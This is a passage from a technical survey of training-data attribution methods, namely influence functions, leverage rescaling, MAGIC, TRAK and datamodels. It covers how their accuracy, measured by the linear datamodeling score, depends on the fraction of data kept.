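$$g_i=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L_i.$$

This is the classical formula from before, except that H is now the Hessian of the summed loss, which absorbs the factor 1/N, and the sign is for adding an example instead of removing it. The gradient $\nabla L_i$ gives the direction in which example i pulls the parameters, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they move before the other examples and the penalty balance the pull.

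This derivation doesn't hold exactly for neural networks. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the first equation fails. The Hessian may be singular or have negative eigenvalues, and for a large network it is too big to store or invert. Researchers therefore substitute simpler matrices. The *Gauss–Newton matrix* keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. A block-diagonal version also ignores curvature between parameters in different layers. K-FAC splits each layer's block into two small factors by assuming that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but recomputes the curvature along each one.

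Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification of the Hessian lowers LDS. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and evaluated at α = 0.5, with 100 subsets and 50 seeds per subset. The exact Hessian generally gave the highest LDS, closely followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix, then its block-diagonal version, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Which simplification lowered LDS most depended on how long the network was trained. In an eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the loss of LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC after 10 epochs (passes through the data), but only 5% after 1,000 epochs, when ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for 47%.

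Better slopes helped at α = 0.5 in these networks, even though the expansion error could have been large enough to hide the improvement. But the networks were small, with layers of 16 to 128 units, and the experiment does not show how much of the remaining shortfall came from the expansion.

### What happens in linear regression

The expansion error is easiest to see in a model whose slopes are exact, and the simplest such model estimates the mean of N numbers. If $e_i$ is the difference between number i and the mean, the slope formula predicts that removing a set R changes the mean by $-\frac1N\sum_{i\in R}e_i$. The true change is $-\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\in R}e_i$, because the new mean is taken over αN numbers instead of N. At α = 0.5, the influence function predicts exactly half the true change for every subset. This error is large, but it doesn't alter the ranking of the subsets, so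 the LDS is 1 if the output is the mean itself.

In linear regression with several features, examples differ in how much they contribute to the Hessian. The *leverage* of example i, with features $x_i$, is $\ell_i=x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i$. It is high when few other examples constrain the model in the direction of $x_i$. Removing example i changes the Hessian from H to $H-x_ix_i^{\top}$, and a standard formula for inverting such a matrix gives

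$$\text{exact effect of removing }i=\frac{\text{influence estimate}}{1-\ell_i}$$

for any output that is linear in the parameters. Since $\ell_i$ lies between 0 and 1, the influence function always underestimates the effect. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 50,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.002 and the correction is negligible. With 1,000 parameters and 2,000 examples, it is 0.5, and removing an example of average leverage has twice the predicted effect. If leverages vary widely, the ranking of examples can change too.

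Removing a random share 1 − α of a large dataset shrinks the data's part of the Hessian to roughly α times its original size. With no penalty, every effect grows by the same factor of 1/α, as it does for the mean, and the ranks stay put. But the penalty does not shrink with the data. In a direction where the data have total curvature h, the influence function multiplies the gradient by 1/(h + μ), whereas the correct multiplier is about 1/(αh + μ). With μ = 1 and α = 0.5:

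| Curvature of the data, h | Multiplier at the full dataset | Multiplier at α = 0.5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/101 ≈ 0.0099 | 1/51 ≈ 0.0196 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1.5 ≈ 0.667 | 1.33 |

In the direction with h = 1, the penalty supplied half of the curvature before any data was removed, so losing data matters less. This difference between directions can make the influence function rank subsets in the wrong order. Suppose the examples missing from subset A have a total gradient of 40 along the first direction, those missing from subset B have a total gradient of 1 along the second, and the output responds equally to both directions. The influence function predicts changes of about 0.40 for A and 0.50 for B, but the correct changes are about 0.78 and 0.67.

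Such reversals happen only between subsets whose predicted effects are fairly close, so they lower the LDS less than the example may suggest. If the gradients along different directions are uncorrelated across examples, the correlation between the influence scores and the correct scores is at least $2\sqrt\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, whatever the curvatures and the penalty, because every growth factor lies between 1 and 1/α. This bound is 0.94 at α = 0.5 and 0.57 at α = 0.1. With the two curvatures in the table, the correlation at α = 0.5 is at least 0.98.

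A ridge penalty alone therefore cannot explain a very low LDS at α = 0.5. But this calculation assumes that every subset has nearly the same Hessian. When a model has about as many parameters as examples, random halves of the data can have very different Hessians, so the growth factors differ from subset to subset.

### Removing groups from convex models

Koh, Ang and colleagues tested the expansion on real data with logistic regression in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). This model has a convex loss and a single minimum, so the slope formula holds and retraining involves no seed noise. They used five datasets covering hospital readmission, spam, two image collections and medical text. For each dataset, they removed 1,700 groups, one at a time. Each group contained 0.25% to 25% of the examples, so α ranged from 0.9975 to 0.75.

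"On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects" tested influence functions on random groups and on groups chosen to make them fail: examples with similar features, examples with similar gradients, and examples that all had a large influence on the same test point. The Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing a group was between 0.89 and 0.99 across all datasets and outputs. The predictions usually had the right sign but were often much too small. The paper also tested groups that arose naturally. The correlation was about 1 for medical examples that shared an automatic labeling rule, and between 0.77 and 0.86 for sentence pairs written by the same crowdworker.

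These correlations are not LDS values at the corresponding α. Each correlation covers groups of very different sizes, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, which makes the ranking easier. However, the coherent groups change the model much more than the random removals in an LDS evaluation do, so the expansion should be more accurate for random removals.

To find the source of the underestimation, Koh and colleagues compared the influence function with a *Newton step*, which subtracts the removed examples' contribution from the Hessian before inverting it but still takes all derivatives at the original parameters. The Newton step is exact for a quadratic loss. On most of the datasets, it came close to the result of retraining even where the influence function was far off. Most of the influence function's error therefore came from using a Hessian that still included the removed examples.

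The effect is clearest when the k removed examples are copies of one example. The Newton step then equals the influence estimate divided by $1-k\ell$, where ℓ is the logistic version of the leverage. If ℓ = 0.01, the Newton step is about 1.1 times the influence estimate for removing 10 copies and 10 times the estimate for removing 90. Because the copies are redundant, the effect grows faster than linearly in k, so the early removals change little and the last ones change a lot.

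The correlation holds if this factor is similar across the groups being compared, but that isn't guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the factor varied so much between groups that the correlation was low, and other data on which some of the influence function's predictions had the wrong sign. A stronger penalty improved the correlation on the real datasets. But their theory allowed for much lower correlations than they observed, and they left the reason for the gap as an open question.

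### Correcting each example for its own leverage

Part of the answer came from Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Their method takes a separate Newton step for each example, as if only that example were missing, and adds up the results. For logistic regression this amounts to dividing each influence estimate by $1-\ell_i$, with

$$\ell_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

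where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for example i. The scores remain additive, so an evaluator can use them in the LDS without any other change, and the extra computation is negligible.

They compared both methods with retraining on five image, email and sound classification tasks, removing 0.1% to 5% of the examples (α from 0.999 to 0.95). Several of the models had many parameters relative to the amount of training data. For example, one that distinguished dogs from fish had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effects of removing examples, while the rescaled version stayed close to them. The two methods agreed when the examples greatly outnumbered the features or when the penalty was strong, both of which keep leverages low.

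If most examples have similar leverages, the rescaled scores are nearly a constant multiple of the ordinary ones. Rubinstein and Hopkins argue that this is why influence functions so often rank groups well while underestimating their effects. In one exception from their results, a task of distinguishing cats from dogs, the relationship between predicted and actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen. The ordinary influence function therefore put the groups in the wrong order, but the rescaled version did not.

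The correction accounts for an example's own curvature, the $\tfrac12c_{ii}$ term in the expansion above and the related higher-order terms. It leaves out the terms that link different removed examples, which are the ones that grow as α falls. For the mean of N numbers, it replaces the divisor N with N − 1, but when half the numbers are removed, the correct divisor is N/2. For linear regression with n random examples and d features, the theoretical guarantee is useful only when the number of removed examples is well below $n/\sqrt d$. The cat and dog task had 9,600 images and 2,048 features, so $n/\sqrt d$ is about 212 images, or 2% of the data. The method may still work beyond that, but it does not turn leave-one-out scores into scores for α = 0.5.

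### Exact slopes for neural networks

For a neural network, a low LDS could come from the expansion itself or from inaccurate estimates of its slopes. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) computes the slopes exactly, which makes it possible to tell the two causes apart. Earlier methods that follow the course of training, such as SOURCE (Bae et al.), only approximate the slopes.

MAGIC treats training as one long calculation and goes backward through its steps, starting with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters. At each step, it calculates how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final loss through that step, and how the model's state before the step affected it. Adding up the weights' contributions over all the steps gives the slope for every example at once. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves some and recomputes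 the rest. Each query takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model.

The calculation requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the output. Ordinary training recipes often fail this condition, so Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted theirs to meet it. Their results therefore describe recipes chosen to suit a linear approximation. They also fixed the training seed, so that retraining on a subset repeats the original run except for the missing examples.

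They tested a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 50 test images as queries, and two language models. They fine-tuned GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters, on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia, and Gemma-2B, which has about two billion, on roughly 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. For all three models, the LDS was close to 1 when they removed little of the data and declined as they removed more, up to 20%. With 1% removed (α = 0.99), the LDS was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. On the same subsets, the existing methods TRAK and EK-FAC reached about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing for Gemma-2B.

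Because MAGIC's slopes are exact and there is no seed noise, any gap between its score and 1 must come from the expansion, apart from rounding. At α = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, this gap was about 0.04. The existing methods fell short of 1 by 0.75 on the same subsets, so the expansion can hardly be their main problem near the full dataset. Some of their shortfall comes from the fixed seed, because MAGIC follows that particular training run and they do not. The rest comes from inaccurate slopes.

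Ilyas and Engstrom conclude from the near-perfect scores at α = 0.99 that their method is in a sense optimal among linear predictors. This holds only close to the full dataset. At α = 0.8, the best additive scores are the examples' average effects in subsets of that size, which may differ from the slopes at the full dataset (α = 1). The decline as removal approaches 20% therefore reflects both a change in the best additive scores and stronger interactions between examples, and the experiment does not separate the two. Scores fitted at α = 0.8 might recover some of the loss.

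Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, give more detailed figures. They also tested a cheaper method, SPELL, which runs the backward calculation on combinations of queries instead of once per query, and estimates the individual slopes from the results. The table shows the LDS for 500 queries, with 300 retrained models at each fraction. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model. The CIFAR-10 results are averages over ten training runs, and the TinyStories results are averages over four.

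| Slopes | CIFAR-10, α = 0.99 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.95 | TinyStories, α = 0.99 | TinyStories, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (500 backward passes) | 0.909 | 0.778 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| SPELL, 100 passes | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.545 | 0.549 |
| SPELL, 50 passes | 0.335 | 0.270 | 0.393 | 0.395 |

The first row isolates the expansion error. Removing 5% of the data instead of 1% lowered the LDS by 0.13 for CIFAR-10 but made no visible difference for TinyStories. The TinyStories run fine-tuned a trained model on only 2,048 examples, so the parameters may have stayed in a region where the output was almost linear in the weights, though the experiment does not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, how low α can go before influence functions stop working depends on the training run.

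Comparing the rows within each column shows how much inaccurate slopes lower the LDS. With 50 passes, SPELL kept 37% of the exact method's LDS on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.99 and 35% at α = 0.95. On TinyStories it kept about 40% at both. The slope error therefore lowered the score by a nearly constant proportion, while the effect of the expansion error depended on α. This is expected if errors in the slopes are unrelated to the way the correct scores change with α. It also means that a method with poor slopes can have a nearly flat LDS curve simply because its LDS is low to begin with.

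### Long training runs

Even a tiny change to the data can have effects that a slope fails to predict, if enough training steps remain to amplify it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied the smallest possible change, leaving one example out of one training step. They tested a related method that follows the training steps backward, not MAGIC itself.

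They first corrected an error in the slopes, which earlier versions of the method calculated as if the models had been trained with plain gradient descent. The models were trained with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales each parameter's update. For GPT-2 at three learning rates, accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84.

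The correlation still depended heavily on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each update. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, it was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001. It was also much higher for examples left out near the end of training than for those left out early. Deng and colleagues attribute both patterns to the expansion, because each step adds a small error that grows with the step size, and these errors accumulate until training ends. But the efficient method they built on also approximates the curvature at each step, so some of the remaining error may come from inaccurate slopes.

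In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters that learned arithmetic from scratch. To limit the number of steps, they took a partly trained model, continued training it for a short window, and attributed only the effect of the data in that window. They then repeated the window without a random 1% of its data. For the larger model, the median LDS was 0.99 in three 100-step windows and 0.86 in a fourth, which began just as the model was starting to solve the test problems. Attribution based only on gradients at the start of the window had an LDS of at most 0.21 in every window where they compared the two methods.

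The LDS was much lower for longer windows at the same α. In the smaller model, with 256 blocks of text per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Batch size also mattered, and because it often varied together with the number of steps, Lee and colleagues do not single out either as the main cause. But the method worked well on short windows and had no predictive value on the 400-step one, even though each subset kept 99% of the data.

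Over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the calculation failed. The gradient that MAGIC carries backward grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{52}$ over the run. The usual 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about $3\times10^{38}$. Nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined, and the largest finite one was about $10^{30}$. Removing a block of text cannot change the loss by nearly that much, so even if a slope this large were accurate, it would apply only to minuscule changes in the block's weight.

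Capping the backward gradient made all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 on two seeds. With 12 subsets per seed, neither value is distinguishable from chance. Capped scores are no longer exact derivatives, so the expansion may not be the only cause of the low LDS.

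## Surrogate methods: fitted or computed at a chosen fraction

An influence function extrapolates from the full dataset to the subsets the evaluator draws. With a surrogate method, researchers can instead choose what fraction of the data to train on for the networks used to compute the scores. Datamodels and TRAK both allow this choice, but datamodels need thousands of retrained networks, while TRAK needs only a handful because it applies an influence formula to each one.

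### Fitting a linear datamodel

Ilyas and colleagues fit a linear datamodel as follows.

1. Choose α and draw m random subsets of the training set, each with αN examples.
2. Train one network on each subset and record its output on every query. Their output is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class.
3. For each query, regress the m outputs on the inclusion indicators $z_{ji}$, which are 1 if subset j contains example i and 0 if it doesn't:

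$$\min_{\theta_0,\theta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f_q(S_j)-\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i z_{ji}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\theta_i|.$$

4. Choose λ separately for each query. They tried 100 values, kept the one that best predicted the outputs of 50,000 held-out networks, and then refitted on all m.

The coefficients $\theta_i$ are the attribution scores. Every query uses the same networks, so fitting 10,000 datamodels takes hardly more training than fitting one. If the query is a training image, the regression leaves out the networks trained on it.

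They did this for CIFAR-10 at four fractions. They also did it for FMoW, a collection of satellite images with 21,404 training examples in 62 classes, with half as many networks at each fraction except 0.1, which they left out. The table splits the CIFAR-10 networks by whether their subset contained a given image, on average:

| Kept fraction α | With the image | Without the image | All networks |
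|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150,000 | 1,350,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.2 | 150,000 | 600,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.5 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.75 | 450,000 | 150,000 | 600,000 |

For every total, the smaller of the two groups has about 150,000 networks. The size of that group limits how precisely the effect of an image can be estimated. Keeping half the data requires the fewest networks to reach a given size for the smaller group. At α = 0.5, a machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 CIFAR-10 networks a day, so the whole set would take about a week.

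Without the penalty (λ = 0), a datamodel fitted to 300,000 networks made worse predictions on new subsets than one fitted to only 10,000 networks with a well-chosen λ.

On new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99, with each actual margin averaged over 100 networks. This correlation pools all the queries, so it isn't an LDS. Some images have much larger margins than others whatever the subset, so predicting only each image's average margin could already give a high correlation. When Ilyas and colleagues instead computed a rank correlation for each query and averaged the results, a datamodel fitted to 100,000 networks reached 0.32. That comparison seems to use single networks as the ground truth, so seed noise lowers the score.

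### Why matching the fraction helps, and when it doesn't

A datamodel fitted at α minimizes its prediction error on the same kind of subset that an LDS evaluation at α draws. If it were fitted on unlimited networks with no penalty, its scores would be the average effects at α. In the example with two duplicates, those average effects had a correlation of 0.83 with the output at α = 0.5, compared with 0.23 for exact leave-one-out scores.

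A real datamodel has to estimate those scores from a limited number of noisy outputs. A rough calculation shows how much this can cost. Estimate the effect of each example by the average output of the networks that had it minus the average output of those that didn't. If V is the variance of a single network's output over subsets and seeds, the error in each estimated effect has variance of about

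$$\frac{V}{m\alpha}+\frac{V}{m(1-\alpha)}=\frac{V}{m\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

Let s be the share of V that comes from the additive effects of the examples. The cosine between the estimated scores and the correct ones is then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+N/m}}.$$

Suppose that N = 50,000 and s = 0.2. The cosine between the fitted surrogate's scores and the correct scores is 0.14 with 5,000 networks, 0.41 with 50,000, and 0.74 with 300,000. Now suppose that the scores from an influence function computed at the full dataset have a cosine of 0.4 with the correct scores at α = 0.5. Even though it is computed at the wrong fraction, the influence function would be more accurate than the surrogate until the surrogate had about 48,000 networks. The L1 penalty makes the surrogate more accurate when only a few training examples matter for each query.

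Park and colleagues found the same problem when they compared TRAK with datamodels fitted to a limited number of networks, at α = 0.5. Their datasets included CIFAR-2 (the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10), QNLI (a question-answering task for a fine-tuned language model), and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

| Dataset | Training examples | Datamodel networks | Datamodel LDS | TRAK networks | TRAK LDS |
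|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 5 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.27 |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 20,000 | 0.34 | 10 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 30,000 | 0.14 | 100 | 0.19 |

In every row, the datamodel was fitted on fewer networks than there were training examples, so it scored lower than TRAK despite having the most direct link to the test. Datamodels can outscore TRAK with enough additional networks.

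Fitting a datamodel on subsets close to the full dataset is harder still. If the effects stay the same size, the variance they cause is proportional to α(1 − α), which is about 25 times smaller at α = 0.99 than at α = 0.5. There is no reason to expect seed noise to shrink too. If the other 80% of the variance in the example above were all seed noise, the surrogate would need about 20 times as many networks at α = 0.99 as at α = 0.5 to reach the same cosine.

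### The subsampling estimator of Feldman and Zhang

The difference between averages in that calculation is an estimator in its own right. Feldman and Zhang used it in 2020 to study how image classifiers memorize their training data. Their output is whether the network classifies the query correctly, so the score is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid i\in S)-P(\text{correct}\mid i\notin S),$$

where S is a random subset that keeps a fixed fraction of the data. They wanted to approximate leave-one-out effects without retraining once per example, and the choice of fraction involves a trade-off. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, random halves make the best use of each network, since they split the networks evenly between those with and without a given example. Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the leave-one-out effect. At any fraction below 1, the estimator measures an average effect at that fraction,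 even if its user wants the leave-one-out effect.

Ilyas and colleagues had shown that this estimator and an unpenalized datamodel agree in the limit of infinitely many networks. With finitely many, the difference was large. They measured how well each predicted the outputs of networks trained on new subsets of CIFAR-10:

| Estimator | Output | Networks | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Correct or not | 25,000 | 0.028 |
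| Difference of averages | Correct or not | 100,000 | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | Margin | 100,000 | 0.213 |
| Regression with L1 penalty | Margin | 100,000 | 0.320 |

Datamodels needed far fewer networks to reach a given correlation, but the largest difference in the table comes from changing the output, not the estimator. The networks were either all correct or all incorrect on over 30% of CIFAR-10 test images, so correctness on those images carries no information about the training data. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Feldman and Zhang, who designed their estimator to measure the influence of single examples, not to predict the results of training on subsets.

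### Using a datamodel away from its own fraction

Ilyas and colleagues gave no rule for choosing α. They fitted datamodels at several fractions because the most useful one varied with the task. On CIFAR-10, they used α = 0.2 to cluster similar images and α = 0.5 to predict the effect of removing images from the full dataset. They used α = 0.75 for the same prediction task on FMoW. They expected a lower α to suit queries that depend on larger groups of examples, but said they lacked a clear theory of its role.

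Let $F(x_1,\dots,x_N)$ be the expected output when example i enters the training set with probability $x_i$. The gradient of F at the point where every probability equals α is the list of average effects at α. A linear datamodel is therefore a first-order Taylor expansion, like an influence function, but around random subsets with a fraction α of the data instead of around the full dataset. Using it near the full dataset means extrapolating from smaller training sets to larger ones, the opposite direction from testing an influence function at α = 0.5.

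This extrapolation worked well in their main test. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 queries, they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen images from the full dataset, which leaves α between 0.974 and 0.9998, and retrained 20 networks on the rest. They chose some of the images by datamodel score and others by similarity to the query or by an influence estimate. Datamodels fitted at α = 0.5 predicted the change in margin with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. On FMoW, the correlation was 0.94 for datamodels fitted at α = 0.75. Datamodels fitted at other fractions also had strong correlations, though each predicted the effects of some types of removal better and others worse.

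However, these are not LDS values near the full dataset. The correlation pools different queries and removals of very different sizes, and many of the removals targeted the images that mattered most. Removing a random 1% of CIFAR-10 takes out few of those images, so the effects to rank are much smaller and closer together. The result does show that scores fitted at α = 0.5 still identify examples that matter when training on the full dataset. When the researchers removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the data, the predictions scattered more but the overall correlation remained high.

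### How TRAK works

TRAK computes its scores from the gradients of trained networks. The model output it attributes to training data is the log-odds f of the correct class. The usual classification loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which has the form of a logistic regression loss even when there are many classes. Park and colleagues use this form in five steps.

1. *Linearize the network.* Replace the output on example i by its tangent at the trained parameters θ*:

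$$\hat f_i(\theta)=f_i(\theta^*)+\nabla f_i(\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This function is linear in θ, so training becomes a logistic regression whose input for example i is the gradient $\nabla f_i(\theta^*)$.

2. *Project the gradients.* A gradient has one entry per parameter, which is far too many for the next step. Multiply it by a random matrix to get a shorter vector, $\phi_i=P^\top\nabla f_i(\theta^*)$. For CIFAR-10, the shorter vector has 20,000 entries. Random projection roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, which are what determine the solution of the regression.

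3. *Apply the leave-one-out formula.* For a logistic regression, one Newton step gives the approximate effect of removing example i on the output for query q:

$$\frac{\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-\ell_i}.$$

Here Φ is the matrix whose rows are the $\phi_i$, $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of example i, R is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$, and $\ell_i$ is the leverage. TRAK drops both R and the denominator, which leaves

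$$\tau_q(i)=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

4. *Average over networks.* Repeat the first three steps for several networks, each trained on a different random subset. The implementation averages the factor $1-p_i$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplies the two averages.

5. *Set small scores to zero.* Move every score toward zero by a fixed amount, and set it to zero if it is smaller than that. This step helped on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two tasks with only two classes.

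Park and colleagues tested the parts of the formula on CIFAR-2. Dropping R raised the LDS from 0.430 to 0.499, for reasons the theory doesn't explain, and dropping the denominator left it at 0.499. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ was essential, since the LDS without it was 0.056. Averaging over networks was also essential, since one network gave an LDS of 0.096 and 100 networks gave about 0.5.

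### TRAK is also an influence function

The classical influence formula multiplies the query's gradient by the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the training loss. In a logistic regression, the Hessian is $\Phi^\top R\,\Phi$, and the gradient of the loss on example i is $-(1-p_i)\phi_i$. Step 3 without its denominator is therefore the influence formula with R omitted. The denominator that TRAK leaves out is the leverage correction that Rubinstein and Hopkins later used to rescale influence functions.

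In *DSDM*, Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024) used TRAK to select training data for language models. They explicitly describe the scores as a datamodel for subsets that lack a single example, with influence functions supplying the coefficients. They then apply this leave-one-out datamodel to arbitrary subsets, which means extrapolating from the full dataset, as adding up influence scores always does.

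Step 4 separates TRAK from an ordinary influence function. Park and colleagues justify using random subsets by the link to datamodels. The average effect of an example at α is its leave-one-out effect averaged over random subsets, so they estimate that effect on several subsets and take the mean. With networks trained on random halves, each estimate is a local derivative, but the average approximates the correct scores for α = 0.5. The ridge penalty from the previous section illustrates this. An influence function computed at the full dataset uses the curvature h + μ, while one computed on half the data uses roughly h/2 + μ, which is the right value for predicting effects at α = 0.5.

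The approximation is loose. In principle, the leave-one-out formula applies only to examples that the network trained on, but Park and colleagues let every network score every example because this worked slightly better. Step 5 also adds some direct fitting, because they choose the cutoff that gives the highest LDS on the trained networks themselves. If those networks were trained on random halves, this tunes the scores for α = 0.5.

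It is less clear how much TRAK gains from the random subsets and how much from averaging out seed noise. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, 100 checkpoints from 100 networks gave an LDS of 0.355, and 100 checkpoints from five networks gave 0.329. Using more than a few different subsets therefore seems to matter little. A comparison with networks trained on all the data would be more informative, but the experiment did not include one.

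TRAK isn't tied to one fraction either. Engstrom and colleagues describe an ensemble in which every network trains on all the candidate data and only the training randomness differs. Such an ensemble averages out seed noise, but its scores are still computed at α = 1.

Researchers ordinarily compute EK-FAC influence scores on models trained with all the data. When they compare these scores with half-data TRAK at α = 0.5, the two methods differ in their formulas, in how much data their networks were trained on, and often in the number of networks. If TRAK scores higher, any of these differences could be the reason. Computing EK-FAC on half-data networks, or TRAK on full-data networks, would help separate their effects.

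A comparison within TRAK suggests that averaging over an ensemble can raise the LDS considerably. Park and colleagues ran a version that used only the last layer, which they call almost equivalent to their last-layer influence function baseline. On CIFAR-10, this version reached an LDS of 0.12 when averaged over 100 networks, while the baseline reached 0.04 with one network. Full TRAK reached 0.41, also with 100 networks, so using all the layers mattered even more. Because all three methods use an influence formula, these results don't show whether such formulas are worse than surrogates at α = 0.5.

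TRAK scores also keep some of their accuracy at fractions other than the one they were computed at. Park and colleagues computed CIFAR-2 scores from networks trained on half the data, then evaluated them at α = 0.75. Queries with a high LDS at α = 0.5 tended to have a high LDS at 0.75 too. The values were lower overall at 0.75, but that evaluation used one network per subset instead of five, and the extra noise could explain the drop. Scores from 100 half-data networks were also about as good as datamodels from 50,000 networks at finding small sets of images whose removal from the full dataset changes a prediction.

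### Surrogates with interaction terms

A linear surrogate can miss interactions between training examples even when it is fitted or computed at the same fraction used in the evaluation. Adding a term for every pair of examples could capture pairwise interactions, but CIFAR-10 has about 1.25 billion pairs, so researchers who fit interactions usually divide the data into a small number of groups and treat each group as a unit.

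Even then, there are too many combinations to give each one its own coefficient. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gets around this by restricting the form of the prediction. One version predicts the output as a sum of R products,

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ \prod_{j=1}^{d}(a_{rj}+b_{rj}z_j),$$

where d is the number of groups and $z_j$ is 1 if the subset contains group j. This has only 2dR parameters but can represent interactions among any number of groups. Two duplicates, for example, contribute $z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$, which equals $1-(1-z_1)(1-z_2)$ and so needs just two products. Ten interchangeable groups also need only two. A second version, called a tensor train, links the groups in a chain and can be more compact when related groups are next to each other.

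The main test used small transformers that had to chain relations learned from different groups of training data. Some of the 24 groups were redundant, and others were useful only in combination. The table gives the surrogates' error in predicting the results of training on new subsets, as a fraction of the variance. The surrogates were fitted to 512 or 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets.

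| Surrogate | Error, 512 subsets | Error, 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| With all pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of subsets hardly improved the linear surrogate, which suggests that its linear form, rather than a lack of data, limited its accuracy. An error of 0.669 guarantees a Pearson correlation of at least about 0.58 between predictions and outputs, and an error of 0.071 guarantees at least about 0.96. But the task was built to contain strong interactions, so the gap is weak evidence about ordinary training sets.

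The gain was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on subsets of facts about sport and music. The linear surrogate explained 58% of the variance in new outcomes and the sum of products explained 67% (correlations of roughly 0.76 and 0.82). Adding all pairs to the linear surrogate didn't help (57%). Each extra term takes data to estimate, so a surrogate with the right form can still predict worse than a simpler one if there are too few retrained models. On AG News, which methods did best depended on the number of observed subsets, but taken over the whole range, simpler nonlinear surrogates did better than tensor networks.

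These figures describe *direct* predictions, in which the surrogate takes the whole subset and returns an output. The LDS instead sums one fixed score for each example in the subset. In the example with two duplicates, a surrogate that included their interaction could predict every output exactly, but no list of scores can have a correlation above 0.83 at α = 0.5 or 0.68 at α = 0.75. To measure how well an interaction surrogate predicts, an evaluator would have to rank subsets by its direct predictions. That correlation would not test attribution scores, and comparing it with the LDS of TRAK or an influence function would mix the quality of the scores with the benefit of dropping additivity.

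An interaction surrogate can still produce scores for an ordinary LDS evaluation. Because it predicts the output for every subset, a single fit is enough to compute the average effects at any α, whereas a linear datamodel would need a new set of networks for each fraction. The accuracy of these scores depends on how well the surrogate predicts subsets of the relevant size. The paper reports a test of a related quantity, the Shapley values, which average the effects over all fractions. For a simple classifier trained on every combination of eight groups, a sum of products fitted to 64 of the 256 combinations estimated the exact values with a lower mean error than the other surrogates compared. With 32 combinations, it was only competitive with them.

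## Why evaluations near the full dataset are dominated by training noise

An influence function should be most accurate near the full dataset, but its accuracy is also hardest to measure there. Two random subsets that each keep 99% of the data are nearly identical, so the choice of subset changes the retrained model's output very little. The random seed can still change the output as much as it does with smaller subsets. An evaluation at α = 0.99 therefore has to detect a much smaller effect than one at α = 0.5, with roughly the same amount of noise.

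### How much the output varies between subsets

Suppose that the output on a query, averaged over seeds, is additive:

$$F(S)=c+\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_iz_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the effect of example i, and $z_i$ is 1 if the subset contains it and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of F over random subsets with exactly αN examples follows in three steps.

1. Each $z_i$ equals 1 with probability α, so its variance is α(1 − α).
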